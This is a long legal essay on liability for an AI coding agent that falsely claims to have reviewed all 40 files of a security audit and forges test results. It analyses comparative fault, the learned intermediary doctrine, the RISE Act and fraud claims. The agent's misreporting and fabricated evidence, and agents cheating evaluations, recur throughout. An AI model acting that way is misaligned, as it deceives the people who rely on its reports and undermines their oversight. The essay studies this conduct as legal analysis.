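Product law has long made it hard to blame people for failing to find a defect. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1965, a buyer's mere failure to discover a defect is no defence to strict liability. The current Restatement allows that failure to count as fault, but only with evidence that a reasonable person would have discovered the defect. It also notes that buyers have little reason to expect a defect in a new product.

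In *General Motors Corp. v. Sanchez* (1999), a man left his pickup running with the gear lever apparently between park and reverse, and the truck rolled and killed him. The Supreme Court of Texas held that he had no duty to search for a defect in the transmission, but it upheld the jury's finding that he was 50% responsible, because he had neglected precautions that drivers should take with any vehicle, such as setting the brake.

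By that reasoning, the consultancy was careless if it skipped a check that a competent firm would make on anyone's work, but not merely because forged test results fooled it. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing citations that a chatbot invented. But a lawyer can look up a citation in a legal database, while checking a test log means finding the command that produced it or running the test again.

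Hand's formula helps identify a reasonable check by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. The expected loss calculated earlier was $300 per job. If reading the whole transcript takes four hours at $150 an hour, it costs $600, so on these figures a user who skips it is not careless.

A spot check is much cheaper. Suppose the consultancy picks five of the 40 files at random and searches the transcript for them. The chance that the agent opened all five is

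(27/40) × (26/39) × (25/38) × (24/37) × (23/36) ≈ 0.12,

so the search has about an 88% chance of exposing the gap. If the agent then returns to the missing files and finds the flaw at the 83.2% rate from OverclaimBench, the check prevents about 73% of the expected loss, or $219. Ten minutes of searching costs $25. A firm that sells security reviews and knows that agents overclaim would struggle to justify skipping it.

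That conclusion assumes the developer gives customers a transcript they can search. If the transcript is hidden or unreadable, the developer bears more of the blame. A consultancy that had already caught its agent inventing results would also have a weaker excuse the second time. In the survey by Mittal and colleagues, people who had experienced a type of failure rated it easier to notice than did people who merely thought it plausible.

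The same omission can also count differently in different lawsuits. The consultancy may owe the client a duty to check the agent's work because it promised the client a review, but it made no promise to the developer to look for defects in the agent.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The most informative recent case on shared fault concerns a car crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He pressed the accelerator, overriding the system's 45 mph limit for that road, and reached 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went past a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

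McGee's admissions strongly favored the defense. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), he acknowledged that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet if he had looked up. He knew that the car was not self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job. Autopilot had locked him out for inattention 23 times in the three months he had owned the car, and he frequently got around the lockout by pulling over, shifting into park and then back into drive.

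But McGee also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. The owner's manual limited Autopilot's steering feature to highways and similar roads, yet the car let him use it on a two-lane county road. Tesla had recorded his misuse without significantly restricting his access. The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it neither braked nor sounded an alert. An AI agent's developer is in a similar position if the agent logged 27 opened files but reported 40.

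The plaintiffs also relied on Tesla's marketing. Tesla said in one commercial that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. The US road-safety regulator concluded that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and that the system did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial, and he did not believe that statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had affected his purchase.

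In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's pretrial argument that McGee was the sole cause of the crash, because an injury can have several legal causes and a jury could find that Autopilot's design had encouraged drivers to rely on it too much. She also rejected Tesla's argument that the danger was too obvious to need a warning. She framed the issue as whether the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was as obvious as the danger of distracted driving. She did dismiss the manufacturing-defect and negligent-misrepresentation claims, as Stempel (2025) reported in *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*.

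In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The law firm Hanson Bridgett puts the compensation at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owed its 33% share of the total, about $42.6 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

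The total may still fall. Tesla said that a pre-trial agreement on punitive damages capped the total at $172 million, but the plaintiffs read it differently (Michigan Public, 2025). Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the appeal was listed as pending in July (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026). Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the appeal court to throw out the judgment or reduce the punitive award.

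Tesla's best argument is about causation. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that there was no evidence McGee would have behaved differently with the design changes the plaintiffs' experts recommended. Those experts had conceded that he might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot. The developer in the audit example could also argue that a consultancy careless enough to skip the transcript would have ignored a coverage line. This argument is less convincing because the consultancy did read the report, where the line would have appeared.

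Who is suing also matters. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* notes that in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the plaintiff was a driver who had been drinking, and the jury cleared Tesla. *Benavides* was the first such trial with a third-party victim. The client, which trusted the consultancy and never used the agent, resembles Angulo more than McGee.

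One jury's percentages do not bind another, but there is a good case for assigning the consultancy a smaller share of fault than McGee's 67%. McGee could have seen the danger by looking up, and the car gave him no signal that the road was clear. The agent, however, gave the consultancy forged tests to support its claim that it had reviewed all 40 files.

### California's AB 316

A developer might also try to blame the agent, arguing that it invented test results without being told to. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars this defence. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI may not argue that the AI autonomously caused the harm.

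The bill's author, Maggy Krell, presented it mainly as a response to chatbots that had drawn children into self-harm (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025), but the text is not limited to chatbots or children. It covers both the consultancy and the developer, so neither can shift the blame to the agent by arguing that it acted independently.

The law does not make either company automatically liable. The client must still prove negligence or a defect, and defendants may present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of any other person or entity. The developer can therefore argue that the consultancy should have checked the transcript. According to the California Legislature's analysis, senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences remained available. Yao reads the law as rejecting an AI's autonomy as a complete excuse, but leaving open how to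 divide responsibility between user and developer.

The hard cases will be those where a developer argues that an agent's autonomy made its behaviour unforeseeable. The developer has no defence merely because the agent acted on its own, but it may have one if no reasonable company could have predicted the behaviour. Published studies and system cards make that argument weak for false completion reports. It would be stronger for a kind of failure that nobody had seen before.

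### A 60–40 split in the audit example

Suppose a jury finds the developer 60% at fault and the consultancy 40%, and the court allows the client to recover the whole $600,000 in tort. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the developer owes $360,000 and the consultancy owes $240,000. Under joint liability, the client can collect the full amount from either company, and a company that pays more than its share can seek contribution from the other.

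If both companies can pay, the client gets $600,000 under either rule. The results differ when one cannot, so the figures below assume that the consultancy has only $50,000.

| | Separate liability | Joint liability |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | $360,000 | $550,000 |
| Consultancy pays | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Client collects | $410,000 | $600,000 |
| Client's uncompensated loss | $190,000 | $0 |

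Florida generally uses separate liability, so Tesla owed only its third of the compensation. California keeps joint liability for financial losses, including the cost of repairing property. Texas generally imposes joint liability only on a defendant whose share of the fault exceeds 50%.

In a state with the Texas rule, a small change in the percentages can therefore greatly change what the developer pays and the client collects. At 60%, the developer is jointly liable and pays $550,000. If its lawyers persuade the jury to reduce its share to 45%, it owes $270,000, and the client collects $320,000 in total. This gives the developer a strong reason to stress the consultancy's failings and may affect how much it invests in safety.

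If the economic loss rule limits the tort claim to the $100,000 spent on the database, the developer's separate share is only $60,000. The client's contract claim against the consultancy does not normally depend on the percentages of fault, but it may be worth little if the contract caps liability or the consultancy cannot pay.

The consultancy may have losses of its own. Suppose the intruder also destroyed consultancy records that cost $100,000 to replace, and the developer's contract terms do not block the claim. If the consultancy was 40% at fault, it can recover $60,000 in most states. If it was 55% at fault, it would recover nothing in most states, but it can still recover $45,000 in California or New York, which reduce damages in proportion to the claimant's fault, however large. At exactly 50%, some states allow half the damages and others allow none. In a few states, including Maryland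 and Virginia, any carelessness by the claimant that contributed to the loss normally defeats a negligence claim.

In 2023, Florida adopted a rule that generally bars plaintiffs from recovering damages for negligence if they are more than 50% at fault. Under that rule, a driver who was injured in a crash like McGee's and was 67% at fault would recover nothing from Tesla, but the bystanders could still collect Tesla's share of their damages.

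The bar does not usually prevent a claim for contribution. If the consultancy were 55% at fault and paid the client the full $600,000 under joint liability, it could generally claim the other 45%, or $270,000, from the developer, unless their contract ruled this out.

### Fault under the European directive

Under the EU's 2024 product liability directive, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's fault contributed to the damage. A third party's contribution does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to that person, although the manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from the third party under national law.

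In the earlier hospital example, an agent skipped a patient's allergy record but reported checking it. The hospital's failure to verify the report would not reduce what the developer owed the patient. In the photograph example, the owner was the one using the agent, so the developer could argue that the owner was careless to wipe the only copy without looking at the new drive. The court would have to decide whether it was reasonable for the owner to rely on the agent's fabricated comparison of the two drives.

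The directive's preamble also counts misuse as foreseeable use if it is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A developer therefore could not easily escape liability by showing that a tired user had accepted a convincing report.

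## The learned intermediary defence

A developer that cannot prove misuse may still argue that it never owed the client a warning. It would say that it dealt with a consultancy whose business is judging software, and that it could rely on the consultancy to tell the client whatever the client needed to know. Drug makers have made similar arguments since the 1960s under the learned intermediary doctrine. If the doctrine covered AI agents, the client's failure-to-warn claim would depend on what the developer had told the consultancy, even if the client saw none of the developer's warnings.

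### The physician between maker and patient

A maker must normally warn the people who use its product, but with prescription drugs and many medical devices it need only warn the physician. Justice Groban (2024) wrote for the Supreme Court of California in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* that the maker must disclose any risk that is more than negligible and not already known to the medical community. The physician then decides what the patient needs to hear. If the maker warns the physician properly and the physician says nothing, the patient can sue the physician but not the maker.

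A federal appeals court first adopted the rule in 1966, and another gave the classic reason for it in *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974). Prescription drugs are complex and affect people differently, and the physician knows both the drug and the patient. Patients can also get the drug only through a physician. In *Centocor, Inc. v. Patricia Hamilton and Thomas Hamilton* (2012), Justice Green of the Supreme Court of Texas counted at least 35 states whose highest courts had adopted some form of the rule or cited it favourably. Only West Virginia's highest court had rejected it, and that state's legislature adopted it in 2016.

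A patient who proves that a drug's maker gave the physician a poor warning must still show that a better one would have made a difference. Patricia Hamilton took Centocor's drug Remicade for Crohn's disease and said it had caused a lupus-like condition. She and her husband won about $4.6 million at trial. The Texas court took the award away because the couple had no evidence that a better warning would have changed her physicians' decision to prescribe the drug.

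California makes it easier for patients to prove that an inadequate warning caused their harm. Michelle Himes blamed electroconvulsive therapy for permanent memory loss, and her physician would have recommended the treatment whatever the device's maker had told him. The court held that she could still succeed if he would have passed on a stronger warning and a prudent patient would then have refused the treatment. The client could similarly argue that even if the consultancy had thought 27 files were enough, it might have told the client that 13 were unopened, and a prudent client would then have rejected the review.

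The maker's lawyers also said that Himes's physician had never read anything the company sent him. The court left open whether that would defeat her claim. The same difficulty arises if a consultancy never opened the developer's system card, because a better card would not have prevented the harm.

The defence has exceptions. Under the Restatement, a maker must warn patients directly if it knows, or should realise, that no health professional will be able to act on the warning. The usual example is a mass vaccination clinic, where no physician weighs the risk for each person. New Jersey's highest court added an exception for drugs advertised to the public, but the Texas court declined to adopt it. The vaccination exception is more relevant to agents, because an operator that forwards hundreds of completion reports without examining any of them is doing much the same as the clinic.

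### Sophisticated users and other intermediaries

The sophisticated user rule, which is easy to confuse with the learned intermediary doctrine, excuses a maker from warning people who already know of a danger or should know of it from their training. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a certified air-conditioning technician sued over a toxic gas that forms when refrigerant gets hot. The Supreme Court of California ruled for the maker because such technicians could be expected to know about the gas. The rule would help the developer most if the consultancy sued. A security firm in late 2026 should probably know that agents overstate what they have done, but it is less clear that it should expect them to forge test results.

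To defend itself against the client, the developer needs a rule that lets it rely on someone else to pass on a warning, and some courts apply such a rule outside medicine. In *Alm v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1986), which Green discusses, a bottle cap flew off and hit a man in the eye. Alcoa had made the capping machine but did not run it or sell the soda. The Texas court said that Alcoa could satisfy its duty by training and warning the bottler, provided the bottler was able to pass on the warning. Alcoa needed "a reasonable assurance that its warning will reach those endangered". It lost on this point because there was evidence that its warning to the bottler was inadequate. The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatement, reports that Utah's highest court has since extended the learned intermediary rule to a manufacturer that relied on a purchaser to warn a passenger.

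Like Alcoa, the developer has no list of the people its customers serve. But the consultancy is an unreliable intermediary for this warning because it has a commercial reason not to tell the client that an agent did the work, let alone that the agent may have invented the tests. Texas courts weigh the reliability of the intermediary against the burden of warning users directly. Here the burden is small, since the agent could include the warning in the document the client receives.

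### Design claims

Etkin and Joralemon (2026) point out in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* that the learned intermediary doctrine is a defence only to the claim that the maker failed to warn. A drug company that warns every physician must still supply a drug free of defects. The client could therefore lose its failure-to-warn claim and still win a design defect claim.

The client would have to plead its design claim carefully. Hamilton had also sued for negligence and fraud, and the Texas court applied the doctrine to those claims too, because all of them were based on a failure to warn. A developer could argue that a claim over the lack of a line reading "27 of 40 files opened" is also a failure-to-warn claim, since the line is arguably just a warning that the agent prints. The client's claim would be safer if it also proposed a checker that sends the agent back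 to the 13 unopened files, because that changes how the agent works regardless of what the consultancy reads.

### The doctrine's premises applied to agents

Etkin and Joralemon distinguish medical AI that works behind a clinician from chatbots that advise patients directly. The doctrine may still protect a developer in the first case, but not in the second, where there is no intermediary. The audit example resembles the first case because the consultancy stands between the agent and the client, but that alone does not justify applying a rule based on assumptions about physicians.

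The rule assumes that the intermediary knows more than the person it serves. The consultancy knows more than the client about software security, but the danger here is that the agent did not do the work. Expertise in security does not reveal whether an agent opened a particular file, so unless the consultancy looked at the transcript, it knew no more about this danger than the client did.

A physician can also judge the risk to a particular patient. If a drug is labelled as dangerous for people with weak kidneys, a blood test can show whether the patient is one of them. A system card that gives a rate of false completion claims provides no comparable way to check an individual report. The consultancy could reasonably be more suspicious of long reviews than of short ones, but it could not tell a false report from a true one without checking the transcript or the software.

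The third assumption is that the intermediary exercises independent judgment. *Beyond Automation* (Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a clinician cannot meaningfully supervise an AI system without enough knowledge, authority, time, information and independence to challenge its output. It regards the comparison with drug labels as strained when the clinician cannot realistically verify what the system did. Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* (2025), written from the drug makers' side, asks whether AI that replaces the physician might count as the learned intermediary. On that approach, a consultancy might have a second agent check the first. An agent that saw only the completion report would add little, but one that read the transcript would be a better check than an engineer who did not.

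The developer can fairly reply that drug makers do not lose the rule's protection just because a physician prescribes carelessly, and that a consultancy that chooses not to exercise independent judgment should not increase the developer's duties. Much of the medical literature also leaves the final decision with the professional. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports that most legal experts still hold the human responsible when AI only makes a suggestion. However, Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, ties the clinician's duty to what a human can reasonably understand and act on. The professional's responsibility also does not by itself excuse the developer, since both can be at fault.

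Finally, the defence requires the maker to have warned the intermediary adequately. "AI can make mistakes" is not an adequate warning, for the reasons already given. Many developers would fail this requirement, so a court would not need to consider the other assumptions.

### Fabricated evidence and the advantage in knowledge

*From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (Shiyi Xu, 2026) is the most direct criticism of the doctrine, which presumes that the clinician is well placed to evaluate the product's risks. Xu argues that when a fluent answer comes with fabricated support, a clinician under real working conditions is less able than the developer to detect the failure. Xu therefore concludes that the doctrine does not fit the technology, and that courts could not fix this by applying the doctrine more carefully.

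In Xu's hypothetical, a hospital's language model recommends 5 mg of the blood thinner apixaban twice a day for an 82-year-old who weighs 58 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.7 mg/dL, a sign of poor kidney function. The prescribing information calls for half that dose if a patient meets at least two of three criteria: an age of 80 or more, a weight of 60 kg or less, and a creatinine level of 1.5 mg/dL or more. This patient meets all three. The model's output includes a false claim that the criteria are not met and a quotation from a nonexistent guideline. A busy physician approves the dose, and the patient bleeds severely.

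The example is weaker than the argument, because a physician could compare three numbers with the drug's label in about a minute. The forged security tests in the audit example suit the argument better, because the consultancy saw only one plausible report and could not check in a reference book whether the agent had run the tests. The developer's software logged every tool call, so the developer could have automatically compared every customer's report with the log.

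Xu proposes that, where a clinician must approve the output, some liability would shift to the developer only if the output was wrong and potentially harmful, it came with fabricated or falsely confident support, and a competent clinician could not feasibly have verified it in normal working conditions. Leaving out evidence would not be enough, so the proposal would exclude most of Grok-4.6's misleading reports in OverclaimBench, which were omissions.

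The forged tests easily meet the second condition, but the third would be a problem for the client. On the earlier figures, a $25 spot check of five files had an 88% chance of exposing the gap. If the consultancy had a searchable transcript, it could feasibly have verified the work, and the loss might stay with it under Xu's test. If the developer hid the transcript or made it unreadable, the test would favour the client. The claim that fabrication reverses the advantage in knowledge therefore holds only while the professional lacks practical access to the record.

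Xu acknowledges that nobody has validated the test and that the feasibility condition needs experiments with clinicians. Xu also notes that the doctrine has no exact equivalent in the civil-law systems of EU countries, so the debate matters mainly in the United States.

### A qualified engineer with the transcript open

The developer's position is much better if the consultancy gives the job to an experienced security engineer and the agent displays the transcript beside its report, with the specific warning proposed earlier about unopened files and invented tests. The engineer knows the danger and where to look for it, and can judge how much a gap matters by checking, for example, whether 13 unopened files contain login code or only harmless images. The client could do little with the same information.

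A court could reasonably find that this warning satisfied the developer's duty to the client. The engineer would be applying a general warning to a particular case, as a physician does with a drug label. If the engineer ignored the warning and delivered the review, the client's complaint would be against the consultancy. The developer's case would be stronger if the agent had printed the notice about the 13 unopened files. But the developer would then have already made the cheapest design change the client could ask for, and would need the doctrine less.

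The law also treats physicians differently from the engineer. Patients cannot legally buy prescription drugs without a physician, while anyone can buy a coding agent. Physicians are licensed and subject to professional discipline, but most American security consultants need no licence. A court that gave weight to these differences might prefer the more flexible test from *Alm* and ask whether giving this warning to this consultancy was a reliable way to protect the client.

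### Lawyers and invented citations

Courts have shown little sympathy for professionals who pass on fabricated AI output. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a case against an airline, the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief citing fake court decisions generated by ChatGPT. When the airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, the judge asked for copies, and the plaintiff's lawyers filed what purported to be the text, which ChatGPT had also generated. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got the reply that it was. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing wrong with using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers have a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of what they file.

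Later penalties have been heavier. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 after finding that 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. It refused to award the other side its legal costs, partly because that side had not noticed the fabrications. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines were not deterring lawyers. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case, including two who had not used ChatGPT but had let the filings go out under their names.

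The consultancy did something similar when it delivered the agent's report as its own work. These decisions support a duty to check, and they would weaken the consultancy's position in any dispute with the client. They help the developer less, because the judges were enforcing duties that lawyers owe to courts and had no reason to consider whether OpenAI should bear part of any loss.

A citation is also much easier to check than an agent's claim that it ran a test. The citation refers to a public document, and a lawyer can usually check it within minutes by searching a legal database. The agent's claim refers to a past event inside the developer's system. Running the test again shows whether the software passes now, but not whether the agent ever ran it. Asking the agent is no more reliable than asking ChatGPT whether the cases it cited were real. Only the log can show whether the test was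 run, and the developer decides whether customers can see it. A developer that wants courts to treat its customers as they treat lawyers should first give those customers a way to check the agent's claims that is comparable to a legal database.

### The RISE Act of 2025

A bill in Congress would give developers far more protection than the learned intermediary doctrine does. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, as S. 2081 on 12 June 2025. The bill would make a developer immune from civil liability for "errors" by an AI product that a learned professional uses to serve a client, if the developer has published certain documents. The immunity would override state law and block design and negligence claims as well as failure-to-warn claims.

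The broad definition of "error" covers output that is "false, misleading, fabricated, deceptive, or incomplete" in a way that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. It also covers failure to perform a task that the product represents itself as able to perform. The overclaim, the forged tests and the 13 unopened files would all qualify. Claimants normally have to prove that harm was foreseeable, but under the first part of this definition that proof would help bring the output within the immunity.

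Even so, the bill would probably not protect the developer in the audit example. A learned professional must be an individual with a licence, certification or other authorisation from a state or federal authority, and security consultants usually have none. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) names engineers among the professionals covered, but most software engineers are unlicensed too.

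The bill fits the earlier hospital example better. If the person using the agent was a licensed pharmacist and the developer met the bill's conditions, the patient whose allergy record the agent skipped could sue the pharmacist and the hospital but not the developer. The patient might reply that the definition requires a professional who exercises independent judgment when using AI, and that this pharmacist merely accepted the report. If a court agreed, the developer would lose its immunity because the pharmacist was careless, which the bill's supporters almost certainly don't intend.

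#### What the developer must disclose

Before release, the developer must publish a model card with details such as evaluation methods, performance, limitations and safeguards against errors. It must publish the model specification, which includes hidden system prompts, guiding documents used in training, and the instructions given to human raters. It may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must give written reasons for doing so. It must also give professionals "clear and conspicuous" documentation of known limitations and failure modes.

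Graders that reward the appearance of success are a leading suspected cause of false reports, and the rule on raters' instructions could expose them. But the text refers to human raters, so a developer might argue that it need not disclose how an automated grader scores an agent's work. The bill also does not require a notice beside each report or a transcript that the professional can search. Lummis's office says that professionals would still have a duty to verify AI output, but the bill does not ensure that they are able to do so.

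The developer has 30 days to update these documents after it releases a new version or discovers a new and material failure. If it misses the deadline, it loses the immunity only if the lack of an update causes harm after that date. Suppose the developer meets every other condition and discovers on 1 September that its agent skips allergy records. Its deadline is then 1 October.

| Patient injured | Documents updated by 1 October? | Would the update have prevented the injury? | Immunity |
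|---|---|---|---|
| 20 September | No | Yes | Kept |
| 15 October | No | Yes | Lost |
| 15 October | No | No, the pharmacist never reads them | Kept |
| 15 October | Yes | No, the pharmacist never reads them | Kept |

The result in the third row is the hardest to defend. The developer breaks the rule but keeps its immunity because the pharmacist has no practical use for its documents.

#### Publishing a known failure

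The immunity does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and the bill preserves state claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. A developer that discloses in its model card that the model has a high rate of false reports meets a condition of immunity, but the disclosure also proves that the developer knew of the danger, and the patient would cite it as evidence of recklessness.

Publication cannot be reckless in itself, or developers would lose the immunity by doing what the bill requires. Recklessness usually requires more than knowing of a risk. Under the Restatement's definition, the person must also fail to take a precaution whose burden is so slight, compared with the risk, that the failure shows indifference. A developer that disclosed the problem, tested remedies and adopted the ones that worked should keep its immunity, but one that disclosed the problem and omitted a $2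 check that would have avoided $240 of expected loss, as in the earlier hypothetical, could well lose it. The bill does not define recklessness, so judges would have to decide how slight the burden must be compared with the risk.

Congress has not acted on the bill. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as "Introduced" on 3 August 2026, eight months after it was meant to take effect. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, and a member of the new Congress would then have to reintroduce it.

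## Claims based on the false statement itself

Claims for misrepresentation and for fraud, which the RISE Act would leave in place, are based on the completion report being a false statement for which someone is legally responsible. They can cover purely financial loss, so the client in the audit example might recover damages even if a court decides that its database is not property. For careless statements, recovering that loss depends on an exception to the economic loss rule.

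### Negligent misrepresentation

The exception appears in section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. As Yao summarises it, the defendant must have supplied false information in the course of business, for someone else's guidance and without reasonable care. The claimant must have justifiably relied on it and lost money as a result. The defendant need not have known that the information was false.

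The client can easily make this case against the consultancy, which sold it a false review and skipped a $25 spot check. But the client already has a contract claim against the consultancy, so the tort claim adds little. A tort claim would add more against the developer, because the client has no contract with it.

The main obstacle is a line of cases that began with accountants. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), recounts *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), in which a lender relied on an audit report that accountants had carelessly prepared for a company. New York's highest court refused to let the lender recover for their carelessness because it had no contract or other special relationship with them. Section 552 extends liability somewhat further, protecting the people the defendant means to guide and a limited group to whom the defendant knows its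 customer will pass the information.

Whether the client belongs to such a group depends largely on how the developer sells the agent. A company that markets an agent to consultancies for writing client security reviews knows that the consultancies' clients will read the reports, while a company that sells a general coding agent knows only that some customers share reports with others. Even if the consultancy typed the client's name into its instructions to the agent, it is unclear whether a court would find that the developer knows text that only software has processed.

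The developer will also argue that the client relied on the consultancy, not the agent. That argument is stronger if the consultancy rewrote the findings under its own name than if it forwarded the agent's document with the forged tests attached. The client's claim also depends on the report's wording. The statement "I reviewed all 40 files" is plainly false. A report that lists findings without mentioning the 13 unopened files may still be actionable as a half-truth, but the client would have to argue that the omission made the rest misleading.

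If the client meets these requirements, it no longer matters whether a database is property, because the restoration cost and the lost business are both financial consequences of relying on the review. The client must still prove that an honest report would have led someone to find and fix the flaw.

### Whose statement the report is

Nobody can sue the agent, which is not a legal person and owns nothing. Air Canada nevertheless tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot said in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after his grandmother's death, and the chatbot on the airline's website told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow such applications once travel was completed, and Air Canada refused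 the refund.

Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees.

The consultancy is in Air Canada's position. It chose the agent and gave its client the result, so it can't defend itself against the client by saying that the agent made the statement. The decision doesn't bind US courts, and it doesn't settle whether the developer is liable, because Moffatt sued only the airline.

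US agency law gives much the same answer. In that field an "agent" is a person who acts on someone else's behalf, and the Restatement (Third) of Agency treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The report therefore becomes the consultancy's own statement when the consultancy delivers it.

Some scholars would go further and hold users and developers liable for an AI system's wrongs, as employers are for those of their employees. Ramakrishnan thinks this would produce arbitrary results. If a model invents the claim that a poisonous mushroom is edible, a court might call the model negligent. But if it copies the claim from a bad database that the developer supplied, the model may have behaved reasonably, even though the developer is just as much to blame. A court would also have trouble judging an agent against competent professionals if nearly all security consultancies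 used the same agent, because it would be comparing the agent with itself.

### Fraud

Fraud requires that the defendant knew the statement was false or was indifferent to whether it was true, and meant others to rely on it. A claimant who proves fraud can often seek punitive damages, and courts are much less willing to let a contract limit liability for fraud.

The consultancy believed the report, so it probably did not commit fraud by repeating the figure of 40. A fraud claim would be stronger if it had told the client that its own engineers had read every file, because it would have known that was false regardless of what the agent reported.

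A fraud claim against the developer is harder. Its staff knew from testing that agents sometimes file false reports, but they had never seen this one and so did not know it was false. The client could try to show recklessness instead, especially if the developer had advertised the reports as verified while its own tests showed otherwise.

The transcript shows that the agent never ran the tests it reported. The client wants the court to treat the developer as knowing this too, without separate proof that it did.

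### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

A pending case raises a similar question about knowledge. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois in March 2026 over a third person's use of ChatGPT. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) recounts the allegations. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024. A year later her lawyer told her she could not reopen it. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and it agreed that he had. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to produce more than 60 filings in two lawsuits, and the filings included one fabricated citation.

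Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. Its three claims, listed in Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026), are interference with a contract, abuse of process and unlicensed practice of law. None is for misrepresentation, because Nippon never believed anything ChatGPT wrote. Interference with a contract is an intentional wrong, so the economic loss rule is less of an obstacle, but Nippon has to prove intent.

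The complaint tried to do this by describing the software's state of mind. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* quotes its allegation that ChatGPT "was aware of the settlement agreement". OpenAI asked the judge in May to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT predicts words from patterns in its training data and cannot have the knowledge or intent that the claims require. In Kalish's view, OpenAI "wants to have its cake and eat it too", because it praises ChatGPT in the same filing as a tool that widens access to justice.

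Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI. It argued that OpenAI showed the necessary intent in the way it trained the model, and that it knew about Dela Torre's conversations because it monitors chats. Nippon also cited legal scholars at Stanford who found that AI agents persist, adapt and strategise in ways that courts usually treat as signs of intent. OpenAI answered that persistence is not enough to show intent, which depends on whether the AI desired the outcome. Nippon then pointed to OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face incident, which described the agents as "hyperfocused" and acting to cheat the evaluation.

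The case was still pending on 9 October 2026. The client in the audit example has stronger facts because, unlike Nippon, it relied on the false statement. It also has a claim that requires only carelessness, so a ruling that software cannot form intent would do little to weaken that claim. A ruling that monitoring gives a developer knowledge of what customers type would help the client considerably, because the client could then argue that the developer knew whom the security review was for.

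Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that Nippon's real complaint is about product design. A design claim would avoid the argument about intent, but the economic loss rule would be an obstacle to recovering legal costs.

### Ramakrishnan's duty to prevent wrongdoing by agents

Ramakrishnan calls such gaps "remedial black holes". Suppose someone tells an agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent does so by defrauding a stranger. Most people would expect a careless developer to pay. But under the ordinary rules on financial loss, the developer is no more liable for carelessness than the accountants in *Ultramares*, or the owner of an escaped parrot whose talk about the stock market leads a listener into a bad investment.

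Ramakrishnan proposes that developers should have a duty to take reasonable care not to release agents whose behavior would be an intentional wrong or a crime if a comparable human did it. A general duty to avoid causing financial loss would be far too broad. So would a duty to avoid enabling fraud, which might apply to a programming teacher whose pupil later became a fraudster.

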